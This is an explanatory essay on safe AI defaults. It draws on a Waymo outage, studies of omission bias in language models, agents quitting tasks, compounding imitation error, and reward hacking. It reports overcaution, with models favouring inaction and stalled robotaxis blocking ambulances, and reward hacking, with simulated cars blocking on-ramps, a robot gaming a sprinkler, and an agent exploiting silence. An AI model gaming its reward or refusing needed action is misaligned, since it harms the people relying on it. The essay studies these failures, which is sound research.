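That day, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But so many cars requested confirmation that a backlog formed, and those waiting for a response added to the congestion.

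Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. There were no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and eventually drove on by themselves after over 96% of them. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates how often cars were stuck at dark signals.

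SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on calls to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. (SFCTA also counts over 1,500 stalled cars, but this is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.) The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold.

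Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days, and that they worked well in smaller outages. The company therefore had good evidence about waiting, but it came from outages in which few cars sent requests at once. In a citywide outage, each minute of waiting did more harm because the streets were already congested, and the waits grew longer because every car depended on the same remote staff.

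Waits like these can grow very suddenly. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, most cars get an answer almost at once, but if twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 12 minutes. These numbers are invented, since Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car, but the example shows why a fleet could cope for hours and then jam when requests rose by half.

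Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault and called the problem an "operational management failure". This seems fair, because a car that is unsure about a dark intersection and expects an answer in seconds is right to wait. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have needed to free certain cars first. A system that treats each car as independent would struggle to free them in the right order.

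Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information they could not detect on their own. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a company manager explained that Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals don't need to send requests to remote workers. Waymo has also set up internal alerts for sudden surges in requests. Whether fewer requests make the cars safer overall depends on how often the remote workers used to catch mistakes.

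### Errors of omission

Neither vehicle case provides a general estimate of the effects of doing nothing, but a study of medical advice does for one type of case. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, with details disguised to protect patients. It lists 4,249 actions the doctors might take across these cases, each rated independently by three doctors on a scale from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 3 or less counted as an *error of commission*, and leaving out an action rated 7 or more counted as an *error of omission*. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

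The researchers then scored the advice of 20 language models and four specialized medical tools. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing. This adviser could not make an error of commission, but its silence had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. Someone who assumed that giving no advice was harmless would therefore have wrongly preferred it to using the models.

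The 37% applies to cases difficult enough that a doctor had referred them to a specialist, so it would probably be lower for routine visits. It also reflects doctors' judgments of potential harm, since no patient acted on the advice. The share of omissions is probably somewhat inflated. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grading software often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions also concerned counseling and follow-up, which a model might not have treated as part of the task. Still, an omission counted as severe only if all three doctors considered it seriously harmful, so these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole imbalance.

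*IatroBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six models, with separate scores for harm by omission and by commission. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while commission scores were below 0.5 for four models and about 0.6 for the other two. The researchers had ranked Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 in advance as the two models with the most safety training. Opus scored 0.16 for commission and 0.79 for omission, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 and 1.13. Opus also did the scoring, so its own low scores deserve some caution, and GPT-5.2's result narrowly missed statistical significance on the planned test.

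Language models may omit advice because they didn't think of it or because they treat inaction as the safer choice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for the second tendency in the form of *omission bias*, a preference for inaction even when its consequences are no better. Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall outcome against a moral rule. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

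In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than the human participants. Cheung and colleagues replicated this in a preregistered study with 490 people. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so a model's advice could depend on whether the question was about doing something or refraining from it, even when the physical action was the same. According to PsyPost, the models still showed both biases in a further set of more realistic dilemmas, while the human participants showed neither.

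These models are now several generations old, and Cheung and colleagues studied moral dilemmas, not medical advice, so omission bias is only a possible explanation for what Wu and colleagues found. Still, that possibility is a reason not to treat a model's preference for inaction as evidence that inaction is safe.

### Agents that may quit

Other evidence favors stopping. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on tasks with simulated software tools, such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. In each of the 144 scenarios, the user meant no harm but left out something important. For example, a user asks an agent to send all his Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Without further instructions, the agent guesses that the first address is correct and sends the money,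 which nobody can then recover.

Each model worked under three sets of instructions. One did not mention quitting. Another mentioned that the agent could quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any of its possible actions or needed more information to act safely, but not if it could get that information safely by itself. A language model then graded each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

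With the detailed instructions, safety rose by an average of 0.39 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Just mentioning the option had a smaller effect, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to a "compulsion to act". In the moral dilemmas, by contrast, models leaned toward inaction, so a model can apparently be too passive when it gives advice and too active when it has a task to finish.

| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Share of tasks quit |
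|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1% |

The average loss of helpfulness slightly understates the effect of quitting, because it includes models that almost never quit. Among the six proprietary models, which gained the most safety (0.64 on average), helpfulness fell by an average of about 0.10. The safety gain still outweighs that loss, though GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its helpfulness score.

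The main limitation is that each run ended when the agent quit, so the experiment could not measure any harm that followed. The value of quitting therefore came from the grading instructions, which gave an agent that quit for a good reason the full 3 points for safety and 2 out of 3 for helpfulness. These scores are reasonable in the Bitcoin case, where the user can read the agent's question, pick an address and lose only a few minutes. They would be less reasonable for an agent that quits halfway through rerouting traffic or dispatching an ambulance. The simulated tools included traffic control and emergency dispatch, but the researchers did not simulate how long a human would take to step in or what would happen in the meantime.

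The experiment is good evidence that these agents often continued when they should have stopped, and that a few sentences of instruction could correct this in the models that followed the instructions. It does not measure how much is lost when an agent stops, because the grading rules set that loss in advance. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse mechanism and suggest that a more capable agent would ask a question and carry on.

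### When stopping is a good default

An agent that stops and waits is betting that someone will take over before anything goes badly wrong. Suppose that, while it waits, serious harm occurs at a constant rate of λ per minute and help arrives at a constant rate of $q$ per minute, so that the average wait for help is $1/q$. If help always solves the problem, the chance that harm comes first is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + q}$$

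The table gives this chance for a process that can wait and for one that can't wait long.

| Average wait for help | Harm rate of 0.01% a minute | Harm rate of 1% a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 minutes | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 38% |
| Nobody comes | 100% eventually | 100% eventually |

Stopping is a good default when the process can wait and someone will take over. A half-written report can wait for days, and its author will come back to it. On the winding road, letting go of the wheel causes harm within seconds. Help can't realistically arrive in time, so the agent has to keep driving until it can stop safely. Handing a decision to a human mentor depends on the same two conditions. So does planning for the worst of several possible worlds, if the plan treats doing nothing as a safe fallback in all of them.

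Stopping can be the right choice even when it isn't perfectly safe. If carrying on has a 20% chance of serious harm and waiting for help has a 9% chance, an agent should wait, other things being equal. If a longer wait raises that 9% to 38%, the agent should not wait, even though its own task looks the same as before.

Designers can estimate in advance how fast harm will build up after an agent stops and how long the agent will wait for help. The rate of harm depends on the state in which the agent leaves things, so an agent that is moving a database should have points in the job where it can stop without leaving the data split between two places. The wait is harder to estimate from ordinary operations, because they rarely include a day when every agent asks for help at once. A company could test this by having a large part of its fleet request help at the same time and timing the answers.

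## How individually familiar actions add up to an unfamiliar outcome

Each Waymo car that waited for a remote worker during the San Francisco power cut was doing something it had done many times before, but so many cars waited at once that they caused trouble. A long series of familiar actions by one system can also add up to an unfamiliar outcome. A lower confidence bound for each action won't reveal this if the action is assessed without the steps around it.

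### Twenty steps to the right

A *reference policy* is a trusted policy that designers want a system to stay close to, often human behavior or a model of it. Suppose the reference policy is a walker who steps left or right with equal chance. Stepping right is as familiar as an action can be, but the chance of twenty steps right in a row is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

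Every other exact sequence of twenty steps is just as improbable, but this is the only one that ends twenty steps to the right. By comparison, 184,756 sequences bring the walker back to the start, which happens 17.6% of the time. A record of 10,000 such walks contains about 100,000 steps to the right, but there is only a 19% chance that any walker got as far as 18 steps to the right of the start, so if there is a cliff at 19, the record probably contains no sign of it.

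A system that counts trials by position would detect that it was running out of data. One that only checks whether each step resembles the reference policy's steps might not, because a slight bias in each step is enough to carry it far from familiar positions. Suppose a new policy steps right 60% of the time. After $T$ steps it will be about $0.2T$ to the right of the start, while the reference walker will typically be within $\sqrt{T}$ of the start on either side. After 100 steps, the new policy will be about 20 to the right, compared with a typical range of 10 for the reference walker, which is unusual but not alarming. After 1,000 steps with the same bias, it will be about 200 to the right, compared with a typical range of 32, and the reference walker would get that far to the right about once in seven billion attempts.

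### How imitation drifts

Mistakes can cause the same drift. In *imitation learning*, a system learns a policy from examples of what an expert did, and the simplest method, *behavior cloning*, treats each example as a question with a correct answer. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this ignores how the learner's own actions influence which situations it will face next. A car that has learned from a careful driver may wander slightly from the middle of the lane. The driver rarely did this, so the car has fewer examples to go by and is more likely to err again. Near the edge of the road it has no examples at all, because the driver never went there.

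This is *compounding error*, the reason a 1% error rate can allow a mistake at practically every one of 100 decisions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives Ross and Bagnell's limit on the learner's expected loss as roughly

$$\min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}$$

where $H$ is the number of decisions and ε is the chance of an error in situations like the expert's. The intuition is that the learner makes its first mistake at decision $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If it is then lost for good, it loses the remaining $H-t+1$ decisions. Adding up these losses for ε = 1% gives the third column of the table.

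| Decisions | Expected mistakes if the learner recovers at once | Expected mistakes if it never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 1,000 |

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for data aggregation. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, trainers let the learned policy run, ask the expert what to do in the situations it actually reached, add those answers to the data, and train again. This supplies the missing examples from the edge of the road. It needs an expert who can answer for situations the expert would never have entered, and in the worst case it does no better than behavior cloning, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* points out. (Some tasks simply offer no way back after a mistake.)

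Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Foster and colleagues found in 2024 that a different training objective can stop error from growing with the number of decisions when the possible situations and actions are finite. For continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, Simchowitz and colleagues showed in 2025 that no change to the learning procedure can rule out exponential growth. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that error can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ decisions if the policy looks only at the current situation. If it instead commits to $k$ actions at a time and imitates the whole group well, error grows at most on the order of $(k+1)^{H/k}$. Over 20 decisions, groups of five reduce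 the factor from about a million to about 1,300.

More data may not help either. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that behavior cloning did markedly worse on longer simulated tasks, while Foster and colleagues had found little such effect in similar ones. In the earlier study, though, the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly. The later paper therefore suggests that performance falls mainly because the learner cannot match the expert, however many examples it is trained on.

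Pessimism can apply to unfamiliar situations as well as unfamiliar actions. In *Dealing with the Unknown*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) noted that most earlier methods for offline reinforcement learning penalized only unfamiliar actions. They lowered the estimated value of situations absent from the data, so that the learner would avoid them or head back toward familiar ones, and reported better results than with penalties on actions alone. But their method identifies unfamiliar situations by disagreement within an ensemble of models, so it can miss errors that all the models share.

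### Counting where a policy goes

To measure this kind of drift, researchers use an *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each situation, or each pair of situation and action. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a definition equivalent to

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The probability is the chance that policy π is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The discount factor γ works as before, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1. A policy's average discounted reward is then the sum, over all situation-action pairs, of each pair's reward times its occupancy.

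Two policies that choose similar actions can still differ greatly in their occupancy, the share of time they spend in each state. Suppose a patient stays healthy until a controller makes one irreversible error. The reference policy has a 1% chance of making the error at each step, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The usual measure of the difference is the *KL divergence*, the average of $\ln(\pi/\beta)$ over the actions of the new policy π, where β is the reference policy. While the patient is healthy, this divergence is only 0.004 per step. Yet with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted share of time the patient spends ill rises from 50% to 66%. If the error chances are instead 0.1% and 0.2%, and γ is 0.999, the divergence per step is ten times smaller, but the share still rises from 50% to 67%.

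Laidlaw and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that, for almost any penalty on the average difference in action probabilities, there is an environment where a policy can increase its penalized score while doing worse than the reference policy at what people want. The weakness comes from averaging, because when the divergence in the patient example is summed over the whole run instead, with the same discounting, it is about 0.13 in both versions.

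### Penalizing visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether penalties on occupancy work better in practice. They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions the reference policy produces. Average traffic speed, for example, correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Under their definition, *reward hacking* occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below what the reference policy achieves. In their traffic simulator, automated cars learned to block the on-ramps. This raised the average speed by letting highway traffic move freely, but cars on the ramps never got anywhere. A brief stop on a ramp is part of ordinary driving, but these cars stayed there indefinitely.

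Their main theorem guarantees that

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ is the standard deviation of each reward under that policy. The correlation between the two rewards is $r$, and χ² measures the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures. The theorem also requires that the new policy never visit a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations. If χ² is 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the lower bound is negative, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss.

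χ² penalizes a policy more heavily than KL does for spending time in situations the reference policy rarely encounters. If a policy spends 50 times as long in a situation as the reference policy does, that situation counts as 50 in the χ² average but only as ln 50, or about 3.9, in the KL average.

The experiments covered five environments. Besides traffic, they included a pandemic simulator whose proxy ignored the political downsides of restrictions, an insulin controller for simulated diabetes patients whose proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin, and a chatbot. In the fifth, a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes but could also stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

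| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 2.4 |
| Reference policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on action probabilities | −1.3 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 6.2 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.2 |
| True reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 | 8.5 |

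Both penalties prevented the worst outcomes. The occupancy penalty did much better for insulin, where it closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. A policy whose doses stayed close to the reference policy's was slightly more likely to give too little insulin, and over time this pushed typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. In traffic the two penalties performed about equally well, and in the pandemic the better one closed only about a tenth of the gap.

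These results are encouraging, but the best weight was identified by its true reward, which a real designer could not see. The form of the penalty also mattered. In traffic, a χ² penalty on visited states alone barely improved on the reference policy.

In the chatbot experiment, the two penalties were equal because the chatbot received a prompt and wrote one response, so its actions didn't affect which prompt came next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

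Visited states can also reveal some changes in the effects of actions. If a patient falls ill and the usual doses start to produce higher glucose levels, the doses still match the record but the glucose levels don't. This works only if designers compare the states visited now with the old record. The training method in these experiments reruns the reference policy in the same environment each time, so after such a change both sets of visited states would shift together.

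### When no penalty weight works

A stronger penalty keeps a system from doing harm in unfamiliar places, but it also keeps the system from doing good there. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether any single weight could separate the two. They trained three agents in each of four small grid worlds. A safe agent learned in a version without the loophole and served as the reference, a hacking agent learned from the flawed reward, and an ideal agent learned from the true one. Each policy then received the score

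$$F(\pi) = J(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{safe}})$$

where $J$ is its return under the flawed reward, $D$ is its distance in occupancy from the safe policy, and λ is the weight. The penalty can select the right policy only if some λ puts the ideal agent above both of the others.

Suppose the safe agent gets a reward of 10, the ideal agent 14 and the hacking agent 30. Suppose also that the ideal agent is at distance 2 from the safe agent and the hacking agent is at distance 5. The ideal agent beats the safe agent only if the weight λ is below (14 − 10)/2 = 2, and it beats the hacking agent only if λ is above (30 − 14)/(5 − 2), or about 5.3, so no value of λ lets it beat both. If the hacking agent's reward were only 18, any λ between about 1.3 and 2 would work.

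Opryshko and colleagues repeated the check with ten training runs, two measures of distance, and two ways of making the agents' choices partly random. The table gives the share of runs in which a suitable weight existed.

| Grid world | Choices weighted by estimated value (χ² / KL) | Best action, with 5% random choices (χ² / KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% / 0% | 60% / 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% / 100% | 40% / 50% |
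| Tomato Watering | 0% / 0% | 30% / 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

This comparison covered three finished policies, so training with the penalty might still have found a useful compromise between them. The researchers were also arguing for their own rival method, which needs a set of experiences known to be free of hacking. Still, the arithmetic is an obstacle whenever the good policy is far from the reference and the bad one earns a high reward.

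The occupancy penalty had worked well in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato world, but they used a different reference policy, and the result depends on how far a good policy has to depart from the reference. They had also proved that in some environments a better policy exists but their guarantee can never certify an improvement. They relied on experiments to show that it often can.

### Staying close to an imitation

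A penalty on distance also needs a reference policy whose probabilities the designers can calculate. Nobody can calculate how likely a person is to write a given sentence, so developers of language models usually penalize distance from a model that imitates human writing. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this penalty can stop constraining a capable system in unprecedented situations, even if the people the model imitates are entirely trustworthy. The preprint, by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), gives the full argument.

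Part of the problem is that a new policy can be close to an imitator of people, and the imitator close to people, without the policy being close to people. Suppose people never take some action, but their imitator gives it a 0.5% chance. The KL divergence of people from the imitator is only 0.005, so it is still an excellent model of them. A new policy that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite KL divergence from people, because the policy sometimes does what they never do.

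The random walker shows how much an optimizer can gain from this. Always stepping right adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), of KL divergence per step. Over 1,000 steps that comes to 693 nats, so even a generous limit on the distance from the real walker would rule it out. The result changes if the real walker is replaced by an imitator trained on thousands of walks, none of them in snow. When it snows, the imitator assigns 99% probability to the walker behaving as usual and 1% to the walker always going right in snow, which no past walk contradicts. It therefore assigns at least 1% probability to any number of consecutive steps right, so the total KL divergence of going right forever is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. After seven such steps, the imitator assigns a higher probability to "always right in snow" than to usual behavior.

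Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favors those with short programs. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator must give some probability to actions the people would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out.
2. An optimizer can seek out those actions and make them its policy.
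3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, such as "search for whatever maximizes this score".
4. An imitator that favors simple explanations is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

For each explanation of the past data, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event $E$ and then switches to a nearly optimal policy. Both fit the record equally well, so the imitator can prefer the original only because its program is shorter. The cost of switching is therefore limited, up to a constant factor, by the extra length:

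$$\mathrm{KL} \;\lesssim\; d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi)$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something. $U$ is the goal the system optimizes, $d$ is a small constant for the planning code, and the last term describes a target score $v$ multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. Neither the amount of training data nor how long the system keeps acting appears in the limit. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extraordinarily slowly. A slightly larger safe distance may therefore require vastly more data.

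To test whether real systems behave like this, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. An unmodified model, Mixtral, wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitation the agent had to stay close to. The agent earned more reward when an automatic rater scored the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation was 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the agent had a fixed total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

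The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to produce a silent student, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of an agent's budget for diverging from the unmodified model. After that, the unmodified model assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used little more of the budget. With a 20-nat budget, the agent could also switch from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the unmodified model above the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

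A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to adopt a behavior that the imitation would produce about once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from their imitation. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was smaller, but the agent was silent about as often with 10 nats and more often with 20. A small average divergence per token can therefore be misleading, as in the patient example.

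Cohen and colleagues say clearly that this does not confirm the theorem. Their idealized imitator cannot run on any computer, and both the model and the training were too weak to produce the failure the theorem predicts. The experiment supports most of the argument but not its third step, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. It also comes from one task and six training runs, after they discarded a seventh in which the agent had learned too little. Their proposed remedy, an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, has no practical version yet. Even with a perfect reference policy, a system that may only do what people would do has less room to outperform them.

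### Too many copies at once

Distance from a reference policy usually describes one copy of a system, but an action that is harmless when one copy takes it can do damage when many do. Suppose a side street can carry 600 cars an hour and about 400 use it. In thousands of recorded trips, drivers who took it got across town in 4 minutes, while the main road takes 10. A navigation app then starts sending more cars down the side street.

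| Cars the app sends each hour | Total cars arriving each hour | Queue after one hour | Trip for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 4 minutes |
| 200 | 600 | 0 | 4 minutes |
| 260 | 660 | 60 | 10 minutes |
| 500 | 900 | 300 | 34 minutes |

(The table assumes that cars arrive evenly. Real queues would start to form somewhat below 600.)

With 500 extra cars, the shortcut soon takes more than three times as long as the main road. No driver has done anything unusual, and once a queue forms, each extra car delays every car behind it by only six seconds. The 4-minute estimate was correct for the recorded traffic. A pessimistic app would have assigned that estimate especially high confidence, and every copy would have produced the same result from the same data. Human drivers with different information would probably have spread out more.

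Designers can treat the total number of users as a missing detail and add it to the description of the action. "Take the side street when 900 cars an hour are arriving" has no record, so its penalty would be large. But a single car can't observe what the other copies are about to do, so someone has to supply the number or limit the total centrally.

### Predictions that change their own results

Taking an action can also change the conditions it relies on. Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of how predictions do this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, traffic forecasts change where people drive, and predictions of where crime will happen change where police go, which may deter the crime. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family that buys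 more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success.

Performative prediction replaces the usual fixed data distribution with $D(\theta)$, where θ stands for the model's parameters, so deploying a different model produces different data. The system itself causes this distribution shift. The recorded data describe the world before the model was deployed, or under the previous model.

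*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges more to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers defaulted when everyone paid the same interest rate. The lender now uses a model to set interest rates by predicted risk, and the group's actual default rate becomes 8% plus half the predicted default rate. The model, trained on the old records, predicts 10%. The old interest rate was what the lender would now charge for a predicted risk of 4%, so the group pays more than before and 13% default. The lender retrains the model on the new results, and it predicts 13%, so 14.5% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual default rates both approach 16%.

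At that point the model's predictions are exactly right, so a check of its accuracy would reveal no problem. But the pricing has raised the default rate to 16%. If the lender had kept charging for a 4% risk, the rate would have stayed at 10%, six percentage points above the prediction. Retraining corrects that error by raising the predicted risk, which raises the price borrowers pay and causes more of them to default. Perdomo and colleagues describe the balance point, where a model is optimal for the data it brings about, as desirable for the decision-maker, but it may not be desirable for anyone else.

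A gradual rollout can expose some of these effects before they do much harm. If the navigation app had added 50 cars an hour each day, a queue would have appeared soon after the total passed 600, and the company could have stopped adding more. Loans are harder to test this way because borrowers may take years to default, and by then the lender may have issued thousands more loans on the same terms.

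## How much safety pessimism over actions buys

Designers use pessimism over actions to prevent mistakes before anyone has seen a result, whereas a gradual rollout exposes them early. Researchers have tested how well this pessimism works, mostly in video games and on simulated robots. Conditions matched the record in only some of the tests.

### When conditions stay the same

Fujimoto and colleagues found that, without pessimism over actions, offline learners can do worse than the agent they learned from. But behavior cloning also avoids untried actions by copying that agent, so pessimism has to outperform imitation to justify its added complexity.

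Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison as a check within a larger study. They used Procgen, a suite of 16 video games (CoinRun is one) that can generate endless new levels. For the check, each learner trained and played on a single level, so nothing changed between the record and the test. Besides imitation, they ran three methods that guard against overestimating untried actions:

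- *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data.
- *Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) rules out actions that are rare in the data.
- *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) learns values without ever estimating an untried action.

When all the data came from an expert agent, imitation did best because the data contained few mistakes. The researchers then mixed in data from an agent that scored half as much, and the three cautious methods matched or beat imitation on most games. This gain comes partly from learning which recorded actions worked, which imitation doesn't do, and pessimism keeps inflated estimates from distorting that learning.

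Staying close to recorded behavior has another benefit, which is that people can check a policy against the record before using it. The simplest check reweights each recorded run by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it. Jiang and Xie give the error of this method as at most on the order of

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C^H}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $H$ is the number of decisions in a run, $n$ is the number of runs, and $C$ is the most by which the new policy multiplies the probability of any action. Suppose the record comes from people who chose between two actions at random, 20 times per run. For a policy that always takes the first action, $C$ is 2 and $C^H$ is about a million. For a policy that makes no action more than 5% likelier than before, $C^H$ is about 2.7, so the same accuracy takes roughly 400,000 times fewer runs.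 (Methods that keep track of situations can often do much better than this for distant policies.) The check assumes, of course, that the world still works as it did in the record.

Pessimism can also apply to harm directly. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, train a learner that underestimates the reward of dangerous or unfamiliar actions and overestimates their *cost*, a separate measure of broken safety limits. They also score each recorded action by the worst cost that follows within $H$ steps:

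$$F(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{0 \le t < H} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an action that does no harm itself but leads to a cost of 1 five steps later scores 0.59. The score can therefore flag situations that look safe but have no safe way out. Tao and colleagues report that their method was safer than competing methods on a standard set of tasks. But the actions' scores come from recorded runs, so an action that never led to harm in those runs will score zero even if it would cause harm today.

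### Several judges instead of one

Developers of language models face the same overestimation problem. They often train a model to produce answers that score well with a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The predicted rating is a proxy for people's actual ratings, so optimizing for it favors answers that the reward model overrates.

Coste and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles as a remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a larger reward model in place of human raters and trained several smaller reward models on the same set of its ratings. This let them see when the smaller models' proxy score kept rising but the larger model's "true" score did not. They scored each answer using either the lowest of the smaller models' scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, which has the same form as a lower confidence bound.

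They first used these pessimistic scores to select the best of many candidate answers, without further training the language model. Over-optimization almost disappeared, and the true score improved by up to 70% over selection with a single reward model. They also used the scores to train the language model. Pessimism reduced over-optimization there too, and prevented it when they added a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

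In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles again did better than single reward models, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs instead of differing only in the last stage of training. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member of the ensemble made the same mistake.

Suppose three reward models score a sound answer 7, 6 and 7, and a flashy one 9, 9 and 3. The flashy answer has the higher average (7.0 against 6.7) but the lower minimum (3 against 6), so a pessimist, who compares minimum scores, picks the sound one. Now suppose all three models overrate long answers and give a padded one 9, 9 and 8. Its minimum is 8, so the pessimist picks the padded answer.

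Both experiments kept the standard of a good answer fixed, so they tested protection against overestimation and not against change.

### New levels and new instructions

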